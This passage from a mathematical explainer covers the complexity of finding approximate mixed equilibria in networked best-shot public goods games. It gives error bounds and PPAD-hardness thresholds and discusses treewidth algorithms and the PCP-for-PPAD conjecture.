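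a + aᵈ = 2c, with a well-supported error of a − c.

In the example, d = 2 and a = 0.618. X, Y and Z each have one undecided source, so contributing is better for them by 0.118. W has two undecided sources, and 0.618² = 0.382, so abstaining is better for W by 0.118.

A different a is best for an ordinary approximate equilibrium, because an inferior action costs a player less if they seldom take it. An undecided player who should contribute abstains with probability a, and so could gain at most a(a − c). One who should abstain contributes with probability 1 − a, and so could gain at most (1 − a)(c − aᵈ). These are equal when

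a² + (1 − a)aᵈ = c.

For d = 2 and c = 1/2, a is 0.597 and the error is 0.058. If there is no limit on the number of sources, aᵈ can be arbitrarily close to 0, so the second bound becomes (1 − a)c. The two bounds are then equal at a = √c, and the error is

c(1 − √c).

This is largest at c = 4/9, where it is 4/27, or about 0.148. The table gives both errors at c = 1/2.

| Most sources per player | Well-supported error | Ordinary error |
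|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.118 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 0.255 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 0.335 | 0.141 |
| 100 | 0.467 | 0.146 |
| no limit | 0.5 | 0.146 |

If every player contributes with probability 1/2, the ordinary error is at most 0.25 on any network. The new bound of 0.146 improves on this, but a gain of that size is still almost 30% of the cost of contributing, so the profile is only a rough prediction of what self-interested players would do.

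These errors are worst-case bounds, and a particular network may allow a much smaller error. In the example, X, Y and Z can each contribute with probability 1/2, as on any one-way ring. If W abstains, it then lacks access with probability only 1/4, so it always abstains. This is an exact equilibrium, which the procedure does not find because it gives all undecided players the same probability.

The same procedure works if players choose how much to provide and each wants a total of one unit from themselves and their sources, with "contribute" now meaning "provide the whole unit". If nobody has more than two sources, undecided players provide 2/5 each. An undecided player with one undecided source should provide 3/5, and one with two should provide 1/5, so both are off by 1/5. Without a limit on sources, providing 1/3 keeps everyone within 1/3 of the right amount. Papadimitriou and Peng prove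 that finding a mixed equilibrium is also PPAD-complete in another version with variable amounts, where only the largest amount provided by a player or their sources counts.

### Where the hardness begins

The algorithms are consistent with the hardness result, which covers every ε below 1/2 at c = 1/2. For each ε, the hardness proof uses networks in which some players have too many sources for the algorithms to work.

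For example, with l = 1, the circuit with one PURIFY gate and one NOR gate becomes a network of seven players: u, v, w, g and a chain of three. Everyone has at least one source, so the procedure fixes nobody. At c = 1/2, each player abstains with probability 0.618, and the profile is well supported with an error of 0.118. When this profile is translated back into the circuit, every node is undecided, which violates the PURIFY gate. However, the profile is not well supported at ε = 0.1. A player may then randomise only if their probability of lacking access is between 0.4 and 0.6, and here it is 0.618 for players with one source and 0.382 for those with two.

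The network does have an exact equilibrium, in which u, v and g each contribute with probability 1/2, h₁ and h₃ always contribute, and h₂ and w never do. This corresponds to the solution in which w = 0 and v is undecided.

The hardness result and the algorithm have the same error threshold. Suppose g has d sources. The PURIFY gadget works if (c + ε)ᵈ < c − ε. With a = c + ε, this condition becomes a + aᵈ < 2c, which holds exactly when ε is below the algorithm's well-supported error for d sources. No other player in the construction has more than two sources. For every limit d ≥ 2 on the number of sources, finding a well-supported equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard below this error and easy above it. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos describe the earlier hardness result as one for networks with unrestricted in-degree, but its proof proves this stronger statement without changing the gadget.

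This answers Do Dinh and Hollender's question. For example, at c = 1/2 with at most three sources per player, the problem is hard up to an error of 0.182 and easy from there on. Proving hardness up to 0.5 under this limit on sources would imply that every PPAD problem has a fast algorithm.

The complexity of finding ordinary approximate equilibria is still unknown for a wide range of ε. The conversion from ordinary to well-supported equilibria shows that finding ordinary equilibria is PPAD-hard for small ε. With at most five sources per player, an ordinary equilibrium with ε = 0.003 would give a well-supported one with an error of 2√0.015, or about 0.245. Finding a well-supported equilibrium is PPAD-hard for errors below 0.255, so finding the ordinary one is also PPAD-hard. At c = 1/2, the problem on general networks is therefore hard up to about 0.003 and easy from about 0.146, and the range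 in between is open. With at most two sources per player, the open range is from about 0.002 to 0.058.

### Networks of small treewidth

If the network is close to a tree, one can find equilibria with a much smaller error. Papadimitriou and Peng give a polynomial-time algorithm for networks of small treewidth that comes as close to an equilibrium as desired.

A simple version works if the number of sources is also limited. Rounding every probability in an exact equilibrium to the nearest multiple of 0.02 changes each by at most 0.01. If nobody has more than ten sources, each Pᵢ changes by at most 0.1, so the rounded profile is a well-supported equilibrium with ε = 0.1. The algorithm therefore needs to consider only 51 probabilities per player, which it can treat as actions, filling in tables much as it does for pure equilibria.

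Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou had already given an approximation method for general games on networks with treewidth up to the order of log n, but it requires a limit on each player's number of neighbours. Without this limit, small rounding errors can add up, and a full table of a player's payoffs can be exponentially large. Papadimitriou and Peng's algorithm handles both problems for treewidth k up to the order of log n / log log n. At this treewidth, (log n)ᵏ is about n, so the algorithm's tables stay polynomial in size only if the number of values stored per player grows no faster than a power of log n.

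### Sharing with one other player

Finding a mixed equilibrium is also easy if each contributor can share with only one other player. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* gives a linear-time algorithm that finds an exact equilibrium in this case.

The procedure for fixed and undecided players can find such an equilibrium. First, each player with outgoing links picks one and ignores the rest, which is harmless because contributors don't care with whom they share. Then the procedure fixes as many players as possible. Each remaining player has at least one undecided source but can be a source for at most one player. Each must therefore have exactly one undecided source, so the undecided players form separate one-way rings. If they all contribute with probability 1 − c, each is indifferent between contributing and not contributing.

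The problem is PPAD-hard again when contributors can share with two or more others. Pure-Circuit remains PPAD-complete even if each node is an input to only one gate. Reducing from this version produces a network in which nobody has more than two outgoing links, so limiting contributors to sharing with two others has no effect.

### Equilibria that fail for some players

A weaker goal is a profile in which most players are close to their best action. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) calls a profile an (ε, δ)-weak equilibrium if at least a share 1 − δ of the players can gain no more than ε by deviating. In 2016, Yakov Babichenko, Christos Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein conjectured that for some fixed ε and δ, it is PPAD-hard even to satisfy all but a share δ of the gates in a generalized circuit. This is called the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture,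 after the PCP theorem on approximation and NP.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture by an internal AI model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which OpenAI introduced on October 6 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, lists the proof as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". "Quasilinear" means that the reduction makes the problem only slightly larger, as the original conjecture required.

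*Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), which mentions OpenAI's proof but keeps the conjecture as a hypothesis, notes that the conjecture is equivalent to hardness of Pure-Circuit when a fixed share of the gates may fail. In the best-shot game with at most two sources per player, each gate becomes at most six players, so if a share δ of the players fail, at most a share 6δ of the gates do. If the conjecture holds, it is therefore PPAD-hard to satisfy all but some small fixed share of the players at c = 1/2, for any well-supported error below 0.118. That share cannot exceed a quarter on these networks unless all of PPAD is easy, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give an algorithm that, for any fixed error above 0, satisfies nearly three quarters of the players or more.
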